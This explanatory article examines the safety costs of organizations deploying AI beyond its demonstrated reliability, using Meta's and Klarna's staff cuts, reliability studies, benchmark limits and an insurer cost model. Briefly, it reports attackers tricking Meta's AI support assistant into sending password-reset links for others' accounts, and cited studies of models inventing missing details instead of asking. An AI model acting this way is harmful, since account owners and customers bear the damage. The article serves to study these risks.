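# Safety costs of organizations deploying AI beyond its demonstrated reliability

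## What it means to deploy AI beyond its demonstrated reliability

An organization deploys artificial intelligence (AI) beyond its demonstrated reliability when it relies on a system for work that nobody has yet shown the system does correctly often enough. These systems include chatbots and voice bots that answer customers, models that assess insurance claims, and AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that can also take actions, such as changing software or resetting a password. Many organizations run such systems alongside their staff. The risk rises when they let staff go, because those people caught errors and handled the cases that went wrong.

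Meta went through much of this sequence in 2026. Reuters reported in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) that in January chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and his senior managers drew up a plan for AI agents to take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees. Executives explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60 percent in two rounds of changes, in May and November. Gergely, in the software engineering newsletter *The Pulse*, described a February trial of small "AI-native" teams and a presentation about teams of three to five people doing the work of ten to twenty.

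On 20 May, hours after Zuckerberg called off planning for a November round of layoffs, Meta laid off 10 percent of its employees. Staff were in open revolt, and internal data suggested that the agents were not raising productivity as managers had hoped. InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), relaying Reuters findings, reports that changes to Meta's internal code rose 220 percent in a year, while new or updated features that reached users rose only 36 percent. Major technical incidents and possible data leaks rose 40 percent, and the time employees spent fixing them rose 70 percent, about twice the growth in features. Meta denied ever planning to dismiss 60 percent of its workforce, saying that the scenarios concerned particular units and included transfers to other jobs. The figures do not isolate a cause, since Meta changed its tools, its team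 sizes and its engineers' assignments within a few months.

### Reliability and capability

Demonstrated reliability is the measured rate at which a system does a given job correctly on cases like those it will face. Capability is what a system can do at its best, which is a poor guide to how consistently it performs.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used ideas from aviation and nuclear engineering to distinguish an agent's reliability from its accuracy. They tested whether an agent gives the same result when it repeats a task, whether it copes with small changes such as a reworded request, whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, and how much damage it does when it fails. Across 15 models and two sets of test tasks, they found that two years of gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Developers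 have since released stronger models, so that gap may have changed.

Two equally accurate agents may not be equally safe to deploy, because a firm can plan around only predictable failures. Suppose each agent handles 90 percent of refund requests correctly. One fails on every request in a foreign currency, so the firm can send those requests to a person. The other fails on one request in ten at random, so nobody can tell in advance which ones to send.

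*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions in which the system will operate, and evidence gathered under those conditions. The evidence applies only to the exact configuration tested, so a firm that changes the model, instructions, tools or workflow has to retest whatever the change affects. The paper also counts it as reliable behavior when a system recognizes that it lacks support for an answer and passes the case to a person.

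Companies often publish figures on how much work their AI does and how much money it brings in or saves, which don't measure how often its answers are correct. In February 2024, the Swedish payments firm Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna equated this to the work of 700 full-time agents and expected it to improve that year's profit by $40 million. 字母榜's *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026) reports that little more than a year later, the chief executive conceded that the cost cutting had gone too far, and Klarna began recruiting people again.

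### Giving work to the AI and removing the people

Assistance means that AI helps staff who still do the work and are responsible for it. Substitution means that AI does work that staff did, and the firm removes those staff or leaves their posts empty. An organization can also have AI handle cases while keeping the people who used to handle them. Giving work to AI and cutting staff are therefore separate decisions, though firms often announce them together.

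Evidence that an AI can handle most cases doesn't show that it can do most of the work. Suppose a support team has just enough time for 100 cases, of which 80 are routine and take five minutes each, and 20 are difficult and take half an hour each. An AI that handles every routine case perfectly takes over 80 percent of the cases but only 400 of the 1,000 minutes of work. If a manager then cuts 80 percent of the team, the remaining staff will have three times as much work as they have time for.

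Removing people is also much harder to undo. A firm that has kept its staff can switch off a faulty system and carry on at its old speed and cost, but one that has dismissed them must recruit on worse terms. SHL, which sells employment tests and so has an interest in the subject, surveyed 2,036 employed adults in the United States and Britain. Among those whose employers had replaced them with AI and then asked them back, 51 percent wanted a substantial pay increase, 42 percent wanted written guarantees of job security and 8 percent would not return, according to SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026). Gartner, a research firm, has also warned of expensive rehiring, according to the headline of Tilo (2026), *Companies that made 'too deep' AI cuts warned of costly rehires*.

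Layoffs can also drive away people the firm meant to keep. Syndio, which makes software for pay decisions, laid off part of its staff in May 2026 to become leaner for the AI era. Its chief executive expected the remaining staff to stay because the job market was weak. Several of the employees the company most wanted to keep resigned over the following months, and in August it reopened positions and rehired an economist it had laid off.

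Companies reverse AI-related job cuts often enough that the practice has a nickname, the "AI boomerang", but the reversals are hard to count, according to *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts* (Bussewitz, 2026), an Associated Press report. A reversal also doesn't always restore what the firm had. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports that the research firm Forrester expects employers to reverse half of their AI layoffs quietly, with offshore or lower-paid workers.

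An anticipatory cut is a staff reduction based on what managers expect AI to do, made before anyone has shown that AI does it. Meta's November round of cuts would have been one if it had gone ahead on the scale of the January scenarios. The safeguard against such cuts is a deployment gate, a condition the firm sets in advance and must meet before it gives AI more work or reduces staff. Handing over work and dismissing people carry different risks, so each needs its own gate, and the one for dismissals should be stricter.

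### The kinds of safety cost

A safety cost is harm to customers, patients, claimants, staff or the public caused by AI errors or by the loss of people who would have prevented those errors.

- Wrong advice and wrong decisions. In March 2026 Meta (2026) launched an AI support assistant worldwide to help users with account problems such as passwords. Attackers then got the support system to send them reset links for accounts they did not own. The flaw lasted about six weeks and potentially compromised 20,225 Instagram accounts, according to Tech Times' *Meta AI Support Breach* (2026). Meta has fixed it; the accounts at risk were those without two-factor authentication, as Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, explained. The abuse began before the May layoffs, so the layoffs did not create the flaw.
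- People who cannot reach help. A customer whose problem the AI cannot solve needs someone to turn to, and part of Klarna's reason for hiring again was to make sure that customers could reach a person.
- Overloaded staff. Some Meta teams lost 30 to 40 percent of their members and struggled with the work that remained, Gergely found. In his view a healthy rota for urgent faults needs at least six engineers, which a team of three to five cannot supply. Overload can follow cuts in a call center too, as at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which withdrew 45 redundancies in 2025 after what the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* described as rising calls and overtime, and which told Information Age that its decision had been wrong.
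- Outages. On 3 September 2026 ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all stopped responding, Claude for nearly three hours and ChatGPT for just over two, according to Backspace's *Industry providers aimed to automate everything until the bots went down* (2026). Backspace sells business telephone and internet services, so it gains when firms worry about this, but the episode does show that a second AI vendor is an uncertain backup.
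- Lost ability to notice and repair errors. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current, and a technician who follows it. No single component has obviously broken. An experienced colleague who remembered the change might have stopped the job, but only if the firm still employed one. At Meta, engineers with critical knowledge of their systems moved to labeling data for AI training, and their teams lost that knowledge.

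### The accounting

Whether substitution saves money depends on four quantities:

net saving = wages saved − cost of the AI − cost of review − expected cost of errors

Staff make errors too, so the last term should count only the difference between the AI's errors and theirs. For each kind of error, this is the product of the number of cases, the AI's error rate minus the staff's, and the cost of one such error. The term is the sum of these products. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, build a mathematical model on the same idea. They add to the price of an AI agent a charge for the risks of unreliability, rule-breaking and reputational damage, and they add to the cost of a worker a charge for human mistakes, absence and turnover. Moving a task to AI lowers total cost only when the AI's risk-adjusted cost is lower than the worker's, so an AI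 that is far cheaper to run can still cost more overall.

An imaginary insurer's helpline answers 200,000 questions a year. The insurer replaces 20 staff who earn $50,000 each with an AI that costs $1 per question, and pays three reviewers $50,000 each to check samples of its answers. After review, the AI still makes minor errors in 3 percent of cases, compared with 1 percent for the staff, and each costs $20 to fix when the customer calls again. It also makes a severe error in one case in 4,000, compared with one in 20,000 for the staff. In a severe error, the helpline wrongly tells a customer that a policy covers some damage, and the customer spends $20,000 on repairs. One in four of these customers wins the money back from the insurer.

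| Item | Amount per year | Who gains or pays |
|---|---|---|
| Wages saved, 20 posts | +$1,000,000 | The insurer gains; the dismissed staff lose their pay |
| Cost of the AI | −$200,000 | The insurer |
| Cost of review | −$150,000 | The insurer |
| 4,000 extra minor errors | −$80,000 | The insurer; customers also lose time |
| Net saving without severe errors | +$570,000 | |
| 40 extra severe errors | −$800,000 | Customers $600,000; the insurer $200,000 |
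| Net saving | −$230,000 | |

The severe errors reverse the result although they occur in only 0.025 percent of the AI's cases. About one extra severe error in every 7,000 cases is enough to eliminate the saving. A pilot would probably miss them. A trial of 2,000 questions has about a 61 percent chance of containing no severe errors, and the insurer would then project a saving of $570,000. Rabanser and colleagues leave harm out of their overall reliability score for a related reason. An average can make an agent look acceptable even if it causes a catastrophe 1 percent of the time.

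The right-hand column matters as much as the total. The insurer's own books show a gain of $370,000 because 30 of the 40 additional customers with large losses never recover their money. Together, the insurer and its customers are $230,000 worse off, not counting the dismissed staff's losses. The books can also omit the cost of review if the firm adds checking to the remaining staff's duties without giving them extra time for it. The Banerjee model has the same limit because it weights AI risk by the organization's own exposure, so it counts harm to a customer only if it leads to a penalty, a claim or a damaged reputation for the firm.

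Experts see a similar split across AI risks in general. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 specialists in several rounds. The panel judged AI users and the people AI affects to be the most vulnerable, but assigned the most responsibility for dealing with the risks to developers of general-purpose AI, governments and standards bodies. The study describes this as a form of moral hazard, in which those best placed to prevent a harm are not the ones who suffer it. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the analysis. The panel rated broad categories of risk, so its ratings support the general pattern but don't show who bears the harm in a particular firm.

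### The opposite mistake

The error term can also be negative. If the insurer's AI made a severe error in only one case in 40,000, half as often as the staff, five fewer customers a year would face a $20,000 loss, and the net saving would rise to $670,000. Keeping the AI off the helpline would then harm those five people, and nobody would record that loss either. Delay can also leave customers without help, since a human helpline may close at night and a cheaper service can answer people who now give up waiting.

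Meta reported results of this kind from early tests, in which AI systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human review teams did and cut the error rate by more than 60 percent, according to daily.dev's summary of a TechCrunch report. The systems also stopped about 5,000 scam attempts a day. These figures are early and self-reported, and Meta kept people in charge of high-risk decisions such as appeals against disabled accounts. If the figures hold up in daily use, going back to human review alone would leave more harmful material online. Meta announced these systems together with the support assistant that attackers later abused, so one company's AI can outperform people at one job and fail badly at another.

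Firms can therefore demand too much reliability from AI as well as too little. A firm that requires AI to be error-free may reject a system that makes fewer mistakes than its staff. A fairer standard is the staff's error rate on the same cases.

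## Why good test results do not show that AI can take over a job

Comparing an AI's error rate with the staff's on the same cases takes time. A manager who wants to decide sooner can use a benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks on which researchers compare models, or a pilot, which is a limited trial inside the organization. A good result from either shows that the AI did well on certain tasks under certain conditions. To conclude that it can take over a job, the manager must also assume that the tasks resemble the job, that the AI will do as well on the next attempt, that it handles long tasks as well as short ones, and that nobody was correcting its mistakes during the trial.

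Writing for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* why the first of these assumptions often fails. Benchmarks usually compare new models with older ones, not with people, and they favor tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train a model to do well on a particular test. Some benchmarks are faulty. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch had looked at eight more benchmarks. It judged one sound and three flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four.

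### Why an average score misleads

An AI can answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to one that looks almost the same. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. Gans (2026) builds an economic model of it in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. He argues that local reliability, the AI's reliability on the task at hand, is what matters to users, but they usually see only an average.

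In the model, all possible tasks lie along a line. The AI has the right answers at scattered points on the line and estimates the answers in between. Its estimates are good close to one of these points and worst in the middle of a long gap. Users cannot see where these points are.

Gans illustrates the consequence with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 meters and 8 meters. Short spans are stiff and long ones sag. The average span is 5 meters, but a person crossing the bridge spends 20 percent of the walk on short spans and 80 percent on long ones, so the average span that person experiences is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Someone who considers spans of up to 6 meters safe would approve the bridge based on the 5-meter average but reject it based on the 6.8-meter one. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 meters,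 which makes the bridge safer everywhere, but the walker still spends 80 percent of the time on the longer spans. Gans uses this to explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores rise.

The same reasoning gives a rule for adopting an AI. Let λ be the number of known points per unit of the line, and let q be the user's tolerance for error, which is high where mistakes are cheap or easy to check. The average benefit of using the AI on a task is 1 − E/q, where E is its expected error. Within a gap of length X, the error averages X/6. If the known points are scattered at random, the average gap is 1/λ long, but the gap into which a random task falls averages 2/λ, because long gaps take up more of the line. The expected error is therefore 1/(3λ). A user who cannot see where the AI fails, and so must use it for everything or nothing, should adopt it only if

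q ≥ 1/(3λ)

A benchmark that gives each gap equal weight, for example by asking one question per topic, would put the expected error at 1/(6λ), half the true figure. If λ is 1 and a firm's tolerance is 0.25, the AI appears to bring a gain of 0.33 per task on the benchmark but brings a loss of 0.33 per task in use.

Firms in this range adopt the AI on what they consider good evidence, but their staff find that it makes the work worse. Gans describes what tends to follow. Managers who have seen strong benchmark results require staff to use the AI. Staff who are short of time give it cases that it handles badly, and mistakes reach customers. Trust falls, and staff quietly limit the AI to tasks they consider safe.

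This is a theory, and Gans does not estimate it for any real product. It also assumes that tasks are spread evenly along the line, which is often not true of a helpline. Many callers ask the same few questions, which an AI's training probably covers well, so the AI could do better in use than on a broad benchmark. A manager cannot tell whether the benchmark average is too high or too low for the firm's work without testing the AI on a sample of the firm's own cases, drawn at random so that nobody picks the easy ones.

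In Gans's model, a user who knows where the AI fails can benefit even from an AI that falls short of the threshold, by relying on it only where it is good. Checking each case can serve the same purpose. Checking is most valuable in the model when the AI is almost good enough to use unchecked, which is also when a manager might be most inclined to stop checking.

### Getting the same task right every time

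An AI that solves a task once may fail at it an hour later. Rabanser and colleagues measured four aspects of reliability: consistency (the ability to repeat a result), robustness to faults and rewording, predictability of failures, and safety.

Their formula for outcome consistency is

C = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of attempts at task t that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks five times, and each succeeds in 80 percent of attempts. One solves the same eight tasks every time and never solves the other two, so its consistency is 1. The other solves every task in four attempts out of five, so its consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Only the first agent's failures are of the kind that a firm can plan around.

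Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that came out between early 2024 and mid-2026:

- from OpenAI, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 in two settings, and GPT-5.5
- from Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash
- from Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7.

The researchers tested the models on two benchmarks. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web research and files. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, changing bookings and issuing refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

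Reliability improved much less than accuracy, with a moderate gain on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for every model, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Most agents still performed well when the researchers made their tools fail on purpose, but many did worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions.

The results on predictability matter most to a firm that plans to pass doubtful cases to staff. Newer models' stated confidence was generally closer to their real success rate. On GAIA, however, their confidence did not become noticeably better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and for some of the newest models it became worse. A confidence threshold would then send the wrong cases to staff. On safety, newer models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the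 wrong amount. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google tested 18 models, most of them released after July 2026. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, and within each group they differ only in details such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used the answers to calculate two scores. The first is the chance of a correct answer on a single try, which is what benchmarks normally report. The second is the chance of answering all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

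| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna, a small model | 74.8% | 25.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when every answer must be right. Refusals account for 4.4 points of the 29.4-point gap. A buyer who compared only the single-try scores would think the two models were similar.

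These figures overstate everyday error rates, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. They also do not show that people are more reliable, because nobody tested whether people could get 16 answers right in a row. On the original questions, individual people scored 90.8 percent and the best models scored 96 to 98 percent, even though the researchers had dropped any question that fewer than three of four people solved.

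People and models found different tasks hard. Logical deduction gave people the most trouble, but models almost always got it right. Models were weak at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. Staff therefore can't judge which cases are safe to hand over by how simple they find them. Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, made up 73 percent of the models' wrong answers. This matters more to an insurer that wants an AI to assess photographs of damage than to one that wants it to answer written questions.

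### How errors add up over many steps

Most jobs involve a series of steps. To settle a refund, an agent may have to identify the customer, find the order, read the policy, work out the amount, make the payment and record it. If every step must go right and each independently succeeds with probability p, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 98 percent of steps right would then complete a 20-step task about 67 percent of the time (0.98²⁰).

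| Success at each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

An agent would need to get about 99.7 percent of steps right to complete 95 percent of 20-step tasks. A pilot that tests steps one at a time could therefore show 98 percent success for a system that fails a third of these tasks.

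Real errors aren't fully independent. In results from Kelly and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon was right 95.6 percent of the time on a single try. If tries were independent, it would get all 16 tries in a group (four versions of a question, four tries each) right about 49 percent of the time, but it did so 80.5 percent of the time. A model that answers a question correctly once tends to do so again, so repeating the same question adds little risk, while changing the question adds much more. The model got all four tries at a question right 93.8 percent of the time. If its results on the four versions were independent, it would get the whole group right 77.4 percent of the time, which is close to the actual 80.5 percent. The steps of a job mostly differ from one another, so the simple formula, which assumes independence, is a fair first estimate for them.

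The formula underestimates the success rate when someone catches mistakes along the way. If a check finds and corrects nine out of ten errors before the next step, the error rate per step falls from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, and the 20-step task succeeds 96 percent of the time. In many organizations, the staff who do this checking are the ones whose jobs the AI is meant to take over.

Results on short tests are too optimistic when the agent gets worse as the task goes on. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on how agents fail. In one group of studies, agents that work through web pages completed 40 to 50 percent of short tasks but fewer than 10 percent when the same tasks came in the middle of a long interaction. The agents lost track of the goal or repeated steps that had already failed. Another study found that when a request lacked a necessary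 detail, models tended to invent a plausible one instead of asking. A customer service agent that did this could change the wrong booking. These studies date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may handle both problems better.

### From tasks to paid work

An AI that can do each part of a job may still fail at the whole job. Albayaydh and colleagues give the example of TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an AI must plan a trip of several days within a budget and other limits. GPT-4 often met individual limits, but only 0.6 percent of its finished plans met all of them. Later systems reached about 10 percent, and about 65 percent when separate software checked the plans.

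*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tested AI agents on 240 whole projects, most of them paid freelance work, in fields including architecture, product design, video and data analysis. The projects had taken professionals 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and trained evaluators compared its work with the professional's to decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5 percent of projects. Around the same time, other researchers had found AI close to human level on isolated tasks such as writing and web search.

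That 2.5 percent figure is out of date, since the agents tested are more than a year old, but it still shows how much the results of two honest tests of the same generation of AI can differ. Even this test was narrower than a job, because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required talking to the client, physical work, or a wait before anyone could judge the result.

Epoch AI's staff tested AI models on work they do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles, and graded the results by the standard they apply to one another's work. In October 2026 they gave 11 of these tasks to six models. Hong and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65 percent of the grading criteria on average.

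*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the second round, which Epoch published on 17 November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor on one task, the analysis of a data center. In research work, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

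An average of 82 percent means that a typical piece of work met most of the criteria and still needed someone to find and fix the rest, not that the AI finished 82 percent of the tasks. That can save staff a great deal of time, but it is weak evidence that AI can replace them, because somebody competent has to know which part is wrong. Epoch is also a small research organization that tested a handful of its own tasks, so its results tell us little about how well AI would do jobs such as handling refunds.

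A pilot inside the firm avoids some of these problems because it uses the firm's own work, but staff usually stay in place during a pilot. If they approve or correct the AI's answers, the pilot measures the AI and the staff together, and its result no longer applies once the staff leave. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work before it takes effect, but may be unacceptable when it works alone. A pilot meant to justify replacing staff with AI therefore has to record what the AI did before anyone corrected it.

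### Whether fast progress makes tests pointless

Some people object that models improve so quickly that a failed test is soon out of date, and there is good evidence for this. In the Google study, GPT-6 Astra failed to get 16.6 percent of question groups fully right, compared with 7.6 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. The share fell from 50.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.1 to 26.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on a test of operating a computer, against 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about half the time per task. Mantell and Stewart note that within six months the best models went from struggling with a difficult strategy game to winning over 90 percent of runs at its basic level. A firm that rejects AI today because of the 2.5 percent result from 2025 is relying on bad evidence.

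In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Claude Fable 5.2, which he used before its launch, "almost" an artificial general intelligence, by which he means an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He thinks its weaknesses are no longer simple errors. The Google results don't fully support this, since the same model got at least one of the 16 answers wrong in about a quarter of the groups of easy questions, though the researchers had chosen those questions because earlier models failed them. Mollick also says that important gaps remain within many tasks, and that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

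Progress is also uneven, so a firm can't conclude from a better benchmark score that its own job has become safe to hand over. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better than its predecessor on the Google questions, yet OpenAI's leading model averaged 65 percent on Epoch's work tasks in both October and November, while Anthropic's rose from 65 to 82 percent. In October, the general benchmarks did not indicate which would pull ahead. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores on Epoch's index of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. A larger model is not always the safer choice either. In the Google study, Claude Opus 5.5 did worse than the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, partly because it refused more questions.

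Some measures of progress also use a lower standard than a firm would accept. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that the length of task agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, as Albayaydh and colleagues report. That figure is for tasks that agents complete half the time, and few firms would let an AI pay claims or refunds if it failed that often. Even if that length grows quickly, the length of task that agents complete 99 percent of the time may stay much shorter.

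Even if the next model will probably be good enough, the firm's customers have to deal with the one it runs now. An insurer that pays its 20 helpline staff a total of $1 million a year would spend $250,000 on their wages during a three-month wait for a better model. But the wait is shorter when models improve quickly, so rapid progress is a reason to test again soon. It does little to justify dismissing staff before that test, since they may be hard to rehire if the improvement comes late or doesn't extend to the firm's own cases.

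Gans's model describes the opposite mistake, in which firms keep avoiding an AI after it has improved. Users learn where an AI is reliable by using it, and they stop using it for tasks where it has failed. If a new version improves on those tasks, they won't notice, because they no longer use the AI there. An AI that misjudged photographs of damage in the spring may assess them correctly in the autumn, but the insurer will find out only if it keeps the photographs, with the correct assessments, and runs each new version on them.

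## How executive targets and budgets lead to staff cuts before the evidence

A firm can learn whether an AI does a job well enough by running it on the firm's own cases for a few months. Many executives say they have cut staff without waiting for the results of such a test. Some, under pressure from boards and competitors, set targets that their managers have to meet. Others commit the money for AI first and plan to recover it by cutting payroll.

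### How many firms cut staff in anticipation of AI

Davenport and Srinivasan (2026), in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance*, reported on a December 2025 survey of 1,006 senior executives. As quoted in Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, the results showed that 39 percent had made low to moderate headcount reductions in anticipation of AI, and 21 percent had made large ones. Another 29 percent were hiring fewer people for the same reason. Only 2 percent had made large reductions because of AI they had put to use.

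The survey's publishers concluded that cuts in anticipation of AI are thirty times as common as cuts based on its actual use. They compared the 60 percent of firms that had made anticipatory cuts of any size with the 2 percent that had made large cuts after using AI. If only large cuts are counted, the figures are 21 percent and 2 percent, a ratio of about ten to one. The gap is still wide, but it depends on executives' own accounts of why they cut.

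The sponsor, Scaled Agile, also has an interest in the subject. It produced the study with the Return on AI Institute (Bacudo, 2026, *Expected AI gains prompt hiring freezes before returns are proven*). Scaled Agile trains companies in ways of organizing work, and the study recommends training for both leaders and staff, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*.

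Other surveys suggest that the cuts are less common or smaller. In October 2025 Goldman Sachs surveyed its bankers, who reported that 11 percent of their client companies were cutting jobs because of AI, including 31 percent of those in technology, media and communications (Fortune, 2025). The bankers may not have heard about clients that left only a few posts empty.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 executives in late 2025, most of them chief financial officers. Duke University runs the main survey with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. The researchers asked which roles and responsibilities AI would replace. In their written answers, 44 percent of the executives described some replacement, half said AI would replace none, and 6 percent were unsure. When a version of the paper came out in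 March, Angelo (2026), in *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year*, wrote that the 44 percent planned AI-related job cuts, which the question had not asked about.

The same executives expected AI to reduce US employment by about 502,000 jobs in 2026 (margin of error 262,000 to 741,000), less than 0.4 percent of the workforce. Firms with 500 or more employees expected AI to cut their headcount by 0.7 percent on average, while smaller firms expected it to add a few jobs. These results can be consistent with those of Davenport and Srinivasan if many firms are each making small cuts.

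### The finding that 90 percent see no productivity gain

A widely repeated finding is that about 90 percent of executives say AI has not raised productivity at their companies. Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*, attributes it to the Atlanta Federal Reserve. The finding comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at three central banks and several universities. The Economic and Social Research Council, the Smith Richardson Foundation and Stanford Impact Labs funded the study.

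Executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia answered a survey between November 2025 and January 2026 about how AI had affected their firms over the past three years. For sales per employee, they chose from five answers ranging from a rise of more than 5 percent to a fall of more than 5 percent. About 89 percent chose "no impact", and more than 90 percent said the same about employment.

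The headline result is weaker than it looks, because 31 percent of the firms did not use AI. If none of those firms reported an effect, about 84 percent of the firms that did use AI also saw none. Sales per employee is a broad measure, and a firm whose AI answers customers faster may not sell more for some time. The answers also predate the models of 2026.

They do show that staffing plans run ahead of results. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years, but most had not yet seen a gain at their own firm to base this forecast on.

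### From the boardroom to the usage target

In a survey by the consultancy Mercer, 99 percent of chief executives expected AI to bring at least some reduction in headcount within two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived*. Only 32 percent of executives thought their organizations were good at combining people's work with AI. Work Forward reports that half of the 604 chief executives surveyed by the consultancy BCG believed that keeping their job depended on getting AI right by 2026. Consultancies sell advice on AI, so they benefit when executives are worried about it.

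Competitors add to the pressure when they announce large cuts. In February 2026 the payments company Block dismissed more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) quotes his statement as evidence of a race to automate. Dorsey was describing what AI could already do, so he would not call the cut anticipatory, but confirming his claim would require comparing AI's error rate with the staff's. Amazon, by contrast, was preparing for advanced AI with a "leaner" workforce when it laid off 14,000 middle managers in October 2025, according to Fortune.

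Chief executives who want to show progress can set a target for headcount, as in Meta's January scenarios, or for how much their staff use AI. In a survey of 2,400 employees and executives by WRITER (2026), 60 percent of companies planned to lay off staff who would not adopt AI, and 75 percent of executives said their company's AI strategy was "more for show" than real guidance. WRITER sells AI agents to businesses and surveyed only people who already use AI at work, so both figures may be too high.

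A target for staff cuts gives managers a reason not to report problems with the AI. Suppose the head of a claims department must cut ten posts by June. If she reports that the AI still misjudges one claim in twelve, she will miss her target and have to find the savings elsewhere, whereas she can meet it by saying nothing. The wrong decisions will surface over the following year, spread across many customers, and some will never be discovered. She can keep the problem within her department without lying, by reporting only the pilot's average score or the number of claims it processed.

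The evidence for this step is indirect, but a study of one company's usage target shows how quickly usage figures can become uninformative. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) followed about 5,000 office, sales and research staff at a large medical-device company in China, which it calls MedTech Corp. In March 2025 the company gave them an AI assistant that could search its technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. Only 14.8 percent tried it in the first month. The chief executive's office then ordered everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. The company warned those who fell short and fined repeat offenders about 2 percent of their monthly pay.

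The order got people to try the tool. By the end of June, 59.1 percent of employees had used it at least once. But the researchers could read every query, and much of the use was there only to meet the target:

- 12 percent of active users submitted exactly 200 queries in a month, and 95 percent submitted no more than 220.
- 31 percent of queries repeated an earlier one or had nothing to do with work.
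- Staff submitted about 3 percent of the month's queries on each working day in the first half of the month, and 7 to 8 percent on each of the last few days.

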